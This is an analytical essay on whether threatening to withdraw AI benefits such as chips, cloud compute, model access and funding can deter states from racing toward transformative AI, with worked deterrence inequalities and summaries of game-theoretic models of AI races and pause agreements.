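# Whether losing AI benefits can deter a state racing for decisive strategic advantage

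## What can be withdrawn, and from whom

Under many proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), a state promises not to train frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In return, a state that leads the field sells it advanced chips and lets its companies and ministries use the leading models. If the first state starts training a frontier system, the leading state cuts off both.

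In this exchange, a state promises restraint, meaning it will hold back from frontier AI development instead of racing to build it as fast as possible and get there before rivals. In return it receives benefits such as chips and model access, which the provider can stop supplying if the state breaks its promise. Whether the prospect of this revocation can keep a state from racing depends a good deal on the benefit and the state.

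From the 1950s the US programme Atoms for Peace offered other countries civil nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later tied access to such technology to a promise not to acquire weapons. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest that the United States could propose an AI agreement on this model. They also note that the treaty fixed an inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states that has become more contentious with time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, raise the same idea more cautiously, calling it speculative that access to frontier AI could draw states into a system of common rules.

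### The benefits on offer

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to widen and speed up international access to the gains from AI. Some advocates want it to promote growth in poorer countries, others to let those countries build and regulate AI on their own terms. Leading states have a more strategic motive, the one relevant to racing. A leading state could open access only to countries that join a safety agreement. It could also promise useful technology and a share of windfall profits to countries that stay out of the race, which would make losing less harmful. A state that believes the promise may do better by cutting its own AI spending and taking its share than by entering an expensive contest with uncertain odds.

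Governments have offered few AI benefits so far. The US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI came with a pledge of $100 million, not much more than the estimated $78 million of compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI. Commercial supply is far larger, so a threat made today to withdraw benefits would mostly concern things that states already buy.

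The main benefits differ widely in how fast a provider can withdraw them.

| Benefit | How fast the provider can stop it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New deliveries within days | Every chip already delivered |
| Cloud compute | At once | Models and data it has already copied home |
| Model access | At once, if the provider runs the model | Past outputs, and any model files it holds |
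| Technology transfer | Only future help | The knowledge and the trained people |
| Money | At the next instalment | Past payments and whatever they bought |
| A seat in decisions | Slowly, if other members must agree | What it learned while it sat there |

Export controls can cut off new chip supplies within a week, but they do not switch off chips already running in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, filed a rule that took effect three days later. Among other things, it requires licences for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

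Some treaty proposals would change this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes schemes in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. The hardware for this is not ready. Dennis and colleagues think controls built into chips need substantial further research, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) add in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that governments may have to retrofit or phase out chips already in circulation.

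Cloud compute is easier to withdraw because the provider keeps the machines and can adjust or end a customer's access as it likes. The November rule also requires a licence for data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented the change as a way to stop buyers from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. But a customer who has already trained a model on rented machines and copied it home keeps the model after access ends.

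Access to a model over the internet can end overnight, as it did in June 2026. Three days after the US company Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to the more capable Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic shut out every customer to be sure of complying. Access began to return on 1 July, after the company accepted a set of security commitments (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

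That episode is good evidence that supply can be cut off quickly, but poor evidence that the threat of a cutoff deters racing, because the dispute concerned a possible security flaw in the model and Washington was not punishing any state for racing. It did show allied governments that they could lose the supply without having broken a promise. This weakens the bargain for recipients, who gain little from restraint if the supply may stop anyway. Dennis and colleagues similarly warn that a leading state could renege and leave the recipient more vulnerable than before.

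A developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Training methods and the skills that engineers have learned abroad cannot be withdrawn either. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after someone has first demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Even a capability that a provider withholds today may therefore be cheap to build in a few years.

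Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on things unrelated to AI. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global AI fund. Recipients have reason to discount such promises from the start, since Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's long-standing foreign aid target in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also treat a voice in AI governance as a benefit in itself. A seat could matter more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests, because it might give a weaker state some say over how the strongest one uses its systems, which no quantity of chips would provide.

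Chips and know-how help a state race, and the state keeps them after a provider withdraws its benefits. The benefits a provider can cut off at once leave the recipient dependent, and Dennis and colleagues discuss that dependence as a route to coercion. Provider and recipient will therefore tend to want different packages of benefits.

### What a racing state hopes for, and what it fears

A state has to weigh the loss of these benefits against what it expects from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have effects this large or larger. AGI is a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The three authors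 acknowledge sceptics who expect slow procurement and production to hold the change back.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals and stop them from catching up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it somewhat more strictly, requiring that the holder get its way across all levers of power and be able to keep doing so indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI can produce such an advantage. For deterrence, whether governments believe it can may matter as much as whether it actually can, since a government that takes the possibility seriously will act on it.

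Winner-take-all belief is the view that the first state to reach transformative AI will gain nearly everything and the rest nearly nothing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces it to writers such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who holds that a lead of months could be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counters that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems but not one that is slightly behind. If so, coming second is bearable and the benefits on offer look more attractive.

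Short timelines are expectations that transformative AI will arrive within a few years or at most a decade. They raise the stakes of any race, because a state that pauses has little time to catch up. They also shrink the loss a provider can threaten, since cutting off chips in the final two years of a race takes away only two years of chips.

Regime security is a government's concern with its own survival in power, as distinct from the safety of the country. It can make the threat of losing AI benefits more or less effective. A government that depends on growth for its popularity may dread an economic cut-off, while one that expects a dominant foreign power to topple it may accept almost any economic loss to avoid falling behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a related fear, which it calls "trampling", that the United States would use a decisive advantage to undermine another country's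 survival.

### What the threat needs in order to work

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, as a prison sentence does for burglary, while deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed, as a good lock does. Revoking AI benefits is mainly punishment. It works as denial only where the racing state needs what the provider takes away. If a state is training its model on rented machines abroad, ending the rental may end the project, but a state that has stockpiled enough chips at home can still finish.

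Revocation works as punishment only if the loss matters to the state, others are likely to detect the cheating, and the provider is willing to act. Weakness in one of these is hard to make up for in the others, because the size of the loss is multiplied by the probabilities of detection and follow-through. If a state would lose benefits worth 100 units, and it sees a 50% chance of detection and a 50% chance that the provider would then follow through, its expected loss is 25 units.

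AI activity is probably easier to detect than one might guess, at least when it involves large data centres. Scholefield and colleagues list the proposed methods. Chip makers could report sales, and cloud providers could report customers who use unusual amounts of compute. Governments could look for undeclared data centres with satellites and infrared imaging, track electricity use, search customs and financial records, and inspect sites at short notice. Establishing what a data centre is doing is harder than locating it. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong.

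A provider may also be unwilling to cut off a customer, because its own companies would lose sales and competitors might take over the market. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of openly published models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets the Chinese model DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. Customers who can switch to such alternatives also lose less when a provider cuts them off.

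A state that means to cheat would probably attempt a breakout, which is a rapid move, usually secret at first, from agreed restraint to a decisive lead. The response window is the time between the start of the breakout and the point where others can no longer undo its effect. Revoking benefits has to hurt the state within that window, because afterwards it may be able to make for itself whatever it has lost, or force others to hand it over.

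A provider never has to carry out a threat that works, so the revocations on record come largely from cases in which the threat had already failed. This selection effect makes such threats look weaker than they are.

### Three kinds of recipient

The leader is the state ahead in AI capability, and a laggard is any state behind it. Laggards vary widely in how far behind they are, and the threat of losing AI benefits means something different to a state far behind than to one close to the leader.

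Most states are far behind in AI. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). Even mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier systems alone, which leaves them, in that paper's terms, with a choice between dependency and weakness. These states have a lot to lose from revocation and almost no prospect of winning a race, so the threat should be very effective against them. Scholefield and colleagues likewise treat shared technology as an incentive chiefly for states that are not at the forefront. But these states also do the least racing, so there is little for the threat to deter. It may be more useful for other purposes, such as keeping a dependent state from passing chips on to a stronger one. US officials cited this risk, known as diversion, when they placed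 the five countries under the November licence rule.

A close rival has its own laboratories and data centres and at least some chips of its own, so losing foreign supply would slow it but not stop it. The provider is also reluctant to give such a state much, and it cannot threaten to withdraw what it has never supplied. US controls on chip sales to China have already used up part of this leverage. Dennis and colleagues can imagine a dominant United States offering competitors limited, conditional benefits as reassurance that their basic interests are safe, though they expect this to be politically difficult. They also warn that sharing certain technologies narrows the gap, and that a laggard may then join a race it would otherwise have sat out, because it has a real chance of winning.

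No provider can cut off the leader, because it makes the chips or models that everyone else fears losing. The nearest exception is the chip supply chain, where the United States depends on firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Those countries could together slow the leader's future purchases, but its existing data centres would keep running. A system of shared keys of the kind Finke describes would restrain the leader more, if the leader agreed to it. Without one, rivals would need other means, and *Against racing to AGI* names sabotage and military strikes as two that a state might use when it sees a competitor pulling ahead.

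## Comparing the lost benefits with the prize

Weighing the lost benefits against the prize matters mainly for states near the front, because most states have no realistic chance of reaching transformative AI first. A state near the front that races loses a few years of chips, model access or payments in exchange for a chance at a much stronger position afterwards. Writing this trade-off as an inequality shows how large the benefits would have to be to deter such a state, and which beliefs would make the threat of losing them useless.

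### The condition for deterrence

Consider a state that has joined an agreement and receives benefits worth b a year. After T years the race ends, either because somebody has won it or because the agreement has held long enough to make a dash pointless. A state that complies throughout collects its benefits for all T years and then holds a position worth V. Its total is

bT + V

A racing state receives benefits only until the provider finds out, d years after the start. Racing costs it c, which covers the money it spends and any penalties other than revocation. There is a chance x that the race ends in catastrophe, for instance because people lose control of the AI, and that outcome counts as zero. Otherwise the state wins with probability p and holds a position worth W, or loses and holds one worth L. On average it can expect

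bd + (1 − x)[pW + (1 − p)L] − c

The threat deters when the first total is the larger. Subtracting bd and V from both totals and moving c across gives

b(T − d) + c > (1 − x)[pW + (1 − p)L] − V

The left side is the benefits the state forgoes by racing plus the direct cost. The right side is how much the state expects racing to improve its final position. The condition favors the threat because it assumes that the provider always detects the breach and always acts on it. Doubt about either assumption reduces b(T − d) proportionally.

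*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes a similar comparison for two equal countries. In the simplest version of its game, each country accelerates if the extra chance of being first, multiplied by the gap in payoff between first and second place, exceeds the shared risk that acceleration adds. Exactly one country gets AGI whatever the two choose, so if both hold back, the race is slower and each is equally likely to win. The game has no provider outside the race that could withdraw benefits. The condition above includes one, so it needs separate terms for b and V.

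### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and only their sizes relative to each other matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Position after complying | 100 |
| W | Position after winning the race | 300 |
| L | Position after losing it | 20 |
| p | Chance of winning | 0.5 |
| x | Chance of catastrophe | 0.1 |
| c | Direct cost of racing | 5 |
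| b | Benefits per year | 4 |
| T | Years until the race ends | 5 |
| d | Years until detection | 1 |

At even odds, the average payoff from winning and losing is 160, and the risk of catastrophe lowers it to 144. This is 44 more than the state gets by complying, or 39 more after the cost of racing. Revocation would take away four years of benefits, worth 16 in total, which is less than 39, so the state races. To deter it, the provider would have to offer benefits worth more than 9.75 a year instead of 4.

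The threat can work if the benefit is compute that the state needs for training. If withdrawing it cuts the chance of winning to 0.35, the expected gain from racing falls to 1.2 after costs, well below the loss of 16. But if the state believes the provider will win anyway, and so expects to end up at 60 rather than 100 by complying, the gain from racing rises to 41.2 and the threat fails again.

| Case | Gain from racing, after costs | Benefits lost | Result |
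|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, V = 100 | 39 | 16 | The state races |
| p = 0.35, V = 100 | 1.2 | 16 | The threat works |
| p = 0.35, V = 60 | 41.2 | 16 | The state races |

With the same numbers, V at 100 and no threat of revocation, the state races if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 35%. The threat raises that threshold to 41%, so it changes behaviour only when the state puts its chance between 35% and 41%. When V drops to 60, the threshold is 25% even with the threat in place, and if complying is as bad as losing, it falls to 9%.

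### Lost income and a lower chance of winning

Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to bring deterring an attack and defending against one into a single theory, and strategists still rely on its distinction between punishment and denial. In the condition above, punishment acts through b and c, and denial acts through p. Denial has a much larger effect. Each percentage point off the chance of winning lowers the value of racing by about 2.5, so losing the whole 16 of income lowers it by about as much as a six-point drop in p. The drop from 0.5 to 0.35 lowers it by almost 38.

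Miles Brundage's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists penalties that fall into these two groups. Ending chip exports or switching off exported chips remotely would lower p. Tariffs, visa bans, limits on financial transactions and embargoes would raise c, and Brundage thinks that pressure beyond the inputs to AI might be more likely to sway certain countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, mentions a purer form of denial, in which parties move key AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

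Punishment can deter without any denial if it is severe enough. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon recalls Thomas Schelling's argument that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A threat on that scale can outweigh almost any prize, even if it is unlikely to be carried out. Revoking AI benefits also requires no military victory, but the harm is tiny by comparison, so doubts about whether the provider will follow through matter much more.

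Supplying compute can weaken deterrence because it raises the recipient's chance of winning, which a cut-off is supposed to reduce. Suppose a provider sells chips worth 4 a year, and the recipient keeps them after a cut-off. If the chips raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, they add 25 to the value of racing but only 16 to the penalty, so the provider would have done better to sell nothing. The two effects are equal at a little over six points. Computing that stays in the provider's own data centres is safer in this respect because the provider can withdraw it.

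Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, adds that deterrence by denial still requires that a state lose a lot by trying. Otherwise it has little reason not to try, even when the odds are poor. Mueller is writing about attacks on AI facilities, but the point also applies to racing. A state that sees little value in complying may race even with a one-in-ten chance of winning, so a provider that has cut the state's chances to that level may not have deterred it.

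Timing limits both kinds of penalty, because a winner no longer needs the benefit. Revocation can hurt a state only before the race is decided or after a defeat. A provider could promise to shut out a defeated racer for good, which might lower L from 20 to 0 in the example. That reduces the value of racing by only 9, because the state sees just a 45% chance of losing without a catastrophe. Adding the 16 gives 25, still well short of 39.

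### What the motives do to the numbers

A state that believes the winner takes all places a higher value on winning (W) and a lower value on losing (L). If winning is worth 600 and losing nothing, the gain from racing at even odds is 165, and the provider would need to offer more than 41 a year to match it. Nearly all of this gain comes from W. Lowering L alone from 20 to zero reduces the gain from 39 to 30, because a racing state may lose.

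The fear of coming second pushes a state towards racing in a different way, by lowering V. Someone who thinks second place is worthless will probably also think restraint is worthless if another state keeps racing. If V falls to L, the state has nothing left to lose by racing. Even a government with the most alarming view of defeat could therefore comply if it trusted the agreement to stop everyone else from racing.

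Fearon's chapter disputes the high estimates of W, at least for nuclear-armed states. Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner destroy all of a careful opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The opponent could add decoys, hide weapons, randomise its moves or deliver bombs by routes other than missiles, and nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. On this view, winning brings less than enthusiasts suppose and losing is survivable. If W falls to 200 and L rises to 60 in the example, the gain at even odds is only 12, and benefits worth 16 are enough to deter.

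The argument is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons, because Fearon expects AGI to make armies better at taking territory from them. Fearon also concedes that AI able to control minds on a large scale would change the argument's conclusion, but considers this fanciful. Whether one accepts it depends mostly on what one thinks AI could do.

A state that loses the race has less to fear if it can steal the winner's model and has the skill to use and improve it. *Against racing to AGI* reports that people generally place AI companies at level two or three of a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. Mueller raises the related possibility that China will choose to be a fast follower, letting American companies develop the technology first and expecting to put it to better use. A state with that strategy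 would need little deterring from the race, though it would spy a great deal.

Short timelines reduce the penalty. In the example, if the race ends in two years, revocation after one year costs the state 4. With ten years to go it costs 36, nearly enough to deter at even odds. Abraham and colleagues find a similar result in a version of their game with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. The returns that countries earn in the meantime count nine times in their decision if that chance is 10%, but only once if it is 50%. Racing may also shorten the timeline, and a state that finishes in two years by dashing loses only the benefits it would have received during those two years.

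A longer detection time has the same effect on the threat as a shorter race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide progress for longer. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

When a ruler fears losing power, L becomes a personal loss such as exile, prison or death. This does not always favour racing. Suppose defeat and catastrophe are both worth −1,000 to the ruler, and the odds are still even. Racing then ends in one or the other 55% of the time, so the ruler should comply unless the agreement seems to carry about a 49% chance of ending in foreign domination. A frightened ruler will lean towards whichever course looks less likely to end in defeat, and benefits worth 16 barely affect the decision.

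Rulers may also feel the lost benefits less than their people do. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, lists as one possible cause of war that leaders enjoy its gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs. A cut-off could likewise fall mainly on hospitals and small companies. If the ruler feels only a quarter of the loss, it counts as 4 instead of 16 in the ruler's decision.

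### Why the value of complying is hard to guarantee

At even odds, the provider in the example is only 23 short of deterring the state. If the provider also fears a race, it should be willing to offer another 23. Fearon's article addresses the same puzzle about war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that both prefer, and a good explanation of war has to show why they fail to reach it. One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain would suit both sides, but one of them would later have a reason to break it and no authority above the states can enforce it.

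Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of conflict, including preventive war, to large and rapid shifts in power. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to a state on the verge of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

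The weak point of an AI agreement is that the provider is often the rising state and cannot guarantee its promise of V. In the third case of the example, the state gave up on the agreement because it expected the provider to win anyway, and no reasonable increase in b would have changed its mind. At V = 60 and a 35% chance of winning, the provider would need to offer more than 10 a year to a state it had already hampered by cutting off its compute.

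One remedy is to deliver the benefits early, while the provider still needs the recipient's restraint, but then the provider has nothing left to revoke. Delivering them in instalments preserves the threat of withdrawal but leaves the recipient relying on a promise that the provider may later have no reason to keep. Mueller thinks that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and conditional on good behaviour, in agreements that leave little incentive to renege. When a decisive advantage is in prospect, the hard part is keeping that incentive small.

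The provider could instead make itself easier to punish. Mueller mentions proposals for the United States to deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack as reassurance, but doubts that this would be simple, since the infrastructure is vast, duplicated in many places and mostly privately owned. This would raise V without transferring any benefits. For a close rival, it might work better than a generous supply of chips, which would also raise p.

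Some recipients may race whatever they are offered. Powell criticises theories in which states fight only because they misjudge each other. He points to Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. A provider that learns more about a determined rival may likewise conclude that it cannot offer enough to make the rival hold back.

### Leaders who do not add up the odds

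The condition gives a benefit the state already has the same weight as an equal gain it might win. In psychology experiments with gambles, people often weigh a loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size, a tendency known as loss aversion. If only the benefits count double, the penalty in the example rises from 16 to 32, still less than 39. But loss aversion applies to everything the state could lose, including its position.

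Suppose a government measures losses from its present standing, worth 100, and counts them double. If the agreement preserves that standing, complying counts as 0, while racing at even odds counts as −44, including the lost benefits, so the government complies. If it expects the agreement to leave it at 60, complying counts as −80 and racing still as −44, so it races. Loss aversion thus strengthens the threat against a state that feels secure and weakens it against one that already sees itself declining. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that strategic desperation led into a disastrous war, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race might feel similarly.

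The first effect works only if the state is already using the benefits before the temptation arises. A state whose hospital system runs on a foreign model can lose that system, whereas a state that was only promised one would miss out on a gain. This is a reason to supply model access early and generously, and the provider can still cut off access later, which it can't do with cash or chips it has already handed over.

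Leaders may also be more cautious than an average over the odds implies. Economists often model caution by valuing each outcome at its square root, so that a step from 0 to 100 matters much more than one from 200 to 300. Without the threat of revocation, a leader who thinks this way would narrowly prefer to race at even odds, with a score of 11.04 against 10.95 for complying. With the threat, racing scores 9.74 and the leader complies. The 16 is therefore enough to deter a cautious leader, though it was far too little to deter one who goes by the average. Mueller observes that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, but also blames major wars in good part on clever, reasonably well-informed leaders who decided badly. Caution therefore strengthens the threat only if the leader recognizes how risky racing is.

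Fear of catastrophe could deter a state from racing even without the threat of losing benefits. At even odds in the example, a 34% chance of catastrophe makes racing a losing bet without revocation, and a 24% chance is enough with it. The example also counts catastrophe as zero, only slightly worse than defeat, which many people would dispute. If catastrophe is worse than −230, the threat of revocation deters racing at the original 10% chance of catastrophe.

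Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad catastrophe would have to be for two states to be better off pausing. They assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control. Under their formula, if the states are evenly matched, are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything, each should pause when the other does once the harm from catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the other keeps racing, the harm has to be almost nine times that value, because a state that pauses alone still faces the risk from its rival's AI. In the condition above, a rival who races therefore also lowers V, which makes restraint worth less.

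*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that lead a state to race should also make it hesitate. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, then racing for it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system, so W and x rise together. *Against racing to AGI* adds that some dangers remain after the race is won. Even if the winner's AI does what its owners want, a small group might misuse it, or competition might push people to gradually hand over power to such systems. Both arguments are sound, but they deter only governments that believe them, and a government that puts the risk at 2% and the prize at 300 will still race.

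Some benefits may matter more to a regime than supremacy does. New medicines, steady growth and the popularity they bring could be worth far more than 4 a year to a government that depends on them, and more still if it has no great ambition to dominate others. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy while the United States concentrates on frontier models. Access to good models would give a state with China's apparent priorities much of what it wants from AI. If the provider extends that access beyond the end of the race, it also counts towards V. At even odds, raising V from 100 to 123 deters as much as raising the yearly benefit from 4 to 9.75, provided the state believes that the access will continue once the provider no longer needs anything in return.

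## What formal models of AI races find

The deterrence condition takes the other side's behaviour as given. In a real agreement, a provider that catches the recipient cheating may start racing too, and a recipient that foresees this may decide not to cheat. Game theory accounts for this by listing each side's possible moves, assigning a payoff to every outcome, and looking for pairs of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone. Most game-theoretic models of AI races leave benefits out and punish cheating with a renewed race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) focuses on benefits. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its logic deserves more weight than its exact numbers.

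### A deal that runs on shared knowledge

In the model, two states each hold a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader is ahead by one or more discoveries. In every period, each state chooses whether to do research. Research costs 1, produces a discovery with some probability, and sometimes causes a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both states. The leader can then share any amount of its extra knowledge with the other state. Each discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains some amount every period and the loser loses some.

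Ordinary discoveries also yield value each period. The leader collects all of it if it alone has the discovery, and the two states split it if both have the discovery.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard does research or the leader fails to share, the deal ends for good and each state does whatever suits it in an open race. Game theorists call this kind of permanent penalty a grim trigger.

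For the laggard, this trigger amounts to a revocation. The leader was already doing research, so the only thing it changes is that it stops the handovers. The laggard keeps everything it has already received, and it knows that if it complies, the leader will reach transformative AI first.

Stafford and Trager find that the size of the gap between leader and laggard determines whether such a deal can hold. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up research, sometimes without a deal. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are worth more, they justify the research on their own, and even a hopeless laggard keeps going. The Goldilocks effect then applies, in which the leader shares only with a laggard close enough to threaten it, and the laggard accepts only if it is not too close.

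In one example, a payoff in the next period counts for 95% of the same payoff today. The payoff is 1 a period for winning and −4 for losing. A researching state makes a discovery 40% of the time, and each new frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The chances of winning below follow from these assumptions.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice |
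|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Races | Would share |
| 2 | 24% | Accepts the deal | Shares |
| 3 | 17% | Would accept | Stops sharing |

The deal holds only at a gap of 2. The threat behind it is quite weak, because a laggard that loses the handovers can make the same discoveries itself at about the same rate. It would spend 1 a period on research and lose about 0.25 a period in expected failures, so it loses at most 1.25 a period by being cut off. Winning instead of losing is worth 5 a period. The threat is enough for a laggard with a 24% chance of winning but not for one with a 35% chance.

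Higher stakes can make this deal easier to sustain, although they made deterrence harder in the previous section's worked example. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the deal fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would always accept, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it stops sharing. The fear of losing therefore gives the leader a reason to keep sharing, as well as giving the laggard a reason to accept.

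The deal can also survive poor monitoring. In one extension, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. Some deals still hold, for instance when transformative AI is probably far off or failures are very damaging. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. This also works for some parameter values, but an honest leader may go so long without a discovery that it has nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot distinguish that from cheating.

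### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay the laggard to stay out of the race. The leader keeps its discoveries, so each one widens the gap and gives it less reason to pay. Eventually the laggard would not race even without payment, and the leader could safely stop paying. The laggard anticipates this and would resume racing before the gap grew that wide. The leader anticipates that too and stops paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the bargain fails from the start.

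Sharing knowledge lets the laggard keep pace, so it can always threaten to start racing again. *The IAEA Solution* gives this as the reason a deal to share knowledge can work when a promise of money would not be believable. Sharing is not always better than cash, however. Cash fails when discoveries come fast but transformative AI is far off. When discoveries come slowly, payments may continue for so long that the laggard is content to wait, and for some parameter values only cash works.

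Stafford and Trager mention online access to a model as another way to compensate a laggard, but do not analyse it. By their logic, it should work more like cash than like knowledge, because the laggard can use the leader's system without learning how to build one, and so falls further behind with each new discovery. The benefits that a provider can cut off most easily therefore do the least to hold it to its promise.

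Sharing knowledge would be difficult in practice because governments would have to agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could release all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. If it released too much, the gap would shrink, and in the example a gap of 1 is already too small.

### A pause that growing compute wears out

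*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which the leader stops too. Two rival powers pause frontier development, as the United States and China would under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and each worries that the other will advance in secret. In the game, each country receives one of four payoffs.

| Outcome for the country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
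| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

These payoffs follow from assuming that surviving is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both race. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint therefore gives each country 90% of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5. A successful breakout gives 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2.

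If the rival catches the breakout in time, it resumes racing and the cheating country gets only 1.0. At a 32% chance of being caught, the average payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, the same as from complying. Even fairly poor detection can therefore deter cheating, because a country gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. But a country that did cheat would succeed 68% of the time, and Gan notes that a government unwilling to accept that risk would have to pay for more monitoring.

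The response also has to be credible. A country that discovers a breakout gets 0.6 if it keeps waiting and 1.0 if it races, so it races.

In the model, monitoring detects cheating at a constant average rate per month, so the chance of detecting it soon enough depends on the length of the response window. If the follower breaks out, that window is the time it needs to overtake the paused leader. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source of progress shrinks as it closes the gap.

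In the model, compute doubles every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips, and the follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Reaching the same 32% in a shorter window takes more intensive monitoring, which both countries have to pay for. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay more than that. The necessary monitoring costs about 1.46 at month 18, which leaves each country slightly better off than in a race, but it would cost 1.80 at month 24. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

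A pause is harder to sustain when the follower has as much compute as the leader. The follower still starts six months behind, but it relies on its own research instead of the leader's ideas and catches up in 4.4 months. A pause requires a window of 6.9 months, so the two countries cannot start one unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the required window to about 3.5 months, which allows the agreement to start.

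This matters for any bargain that offers chips in exchange for restraint, because the chips move the recipient towards the equal-compute case. Gan also considers a follower that researches at 27% of the leader's pace instead of 13% and learns correspondingly less from the leader. The last workable date then moves from month 18.9 to month 8. The previous section's example showed chips raising a recipient's chance of winning, and in Gan's model they also reduce the time the provider has to respond.

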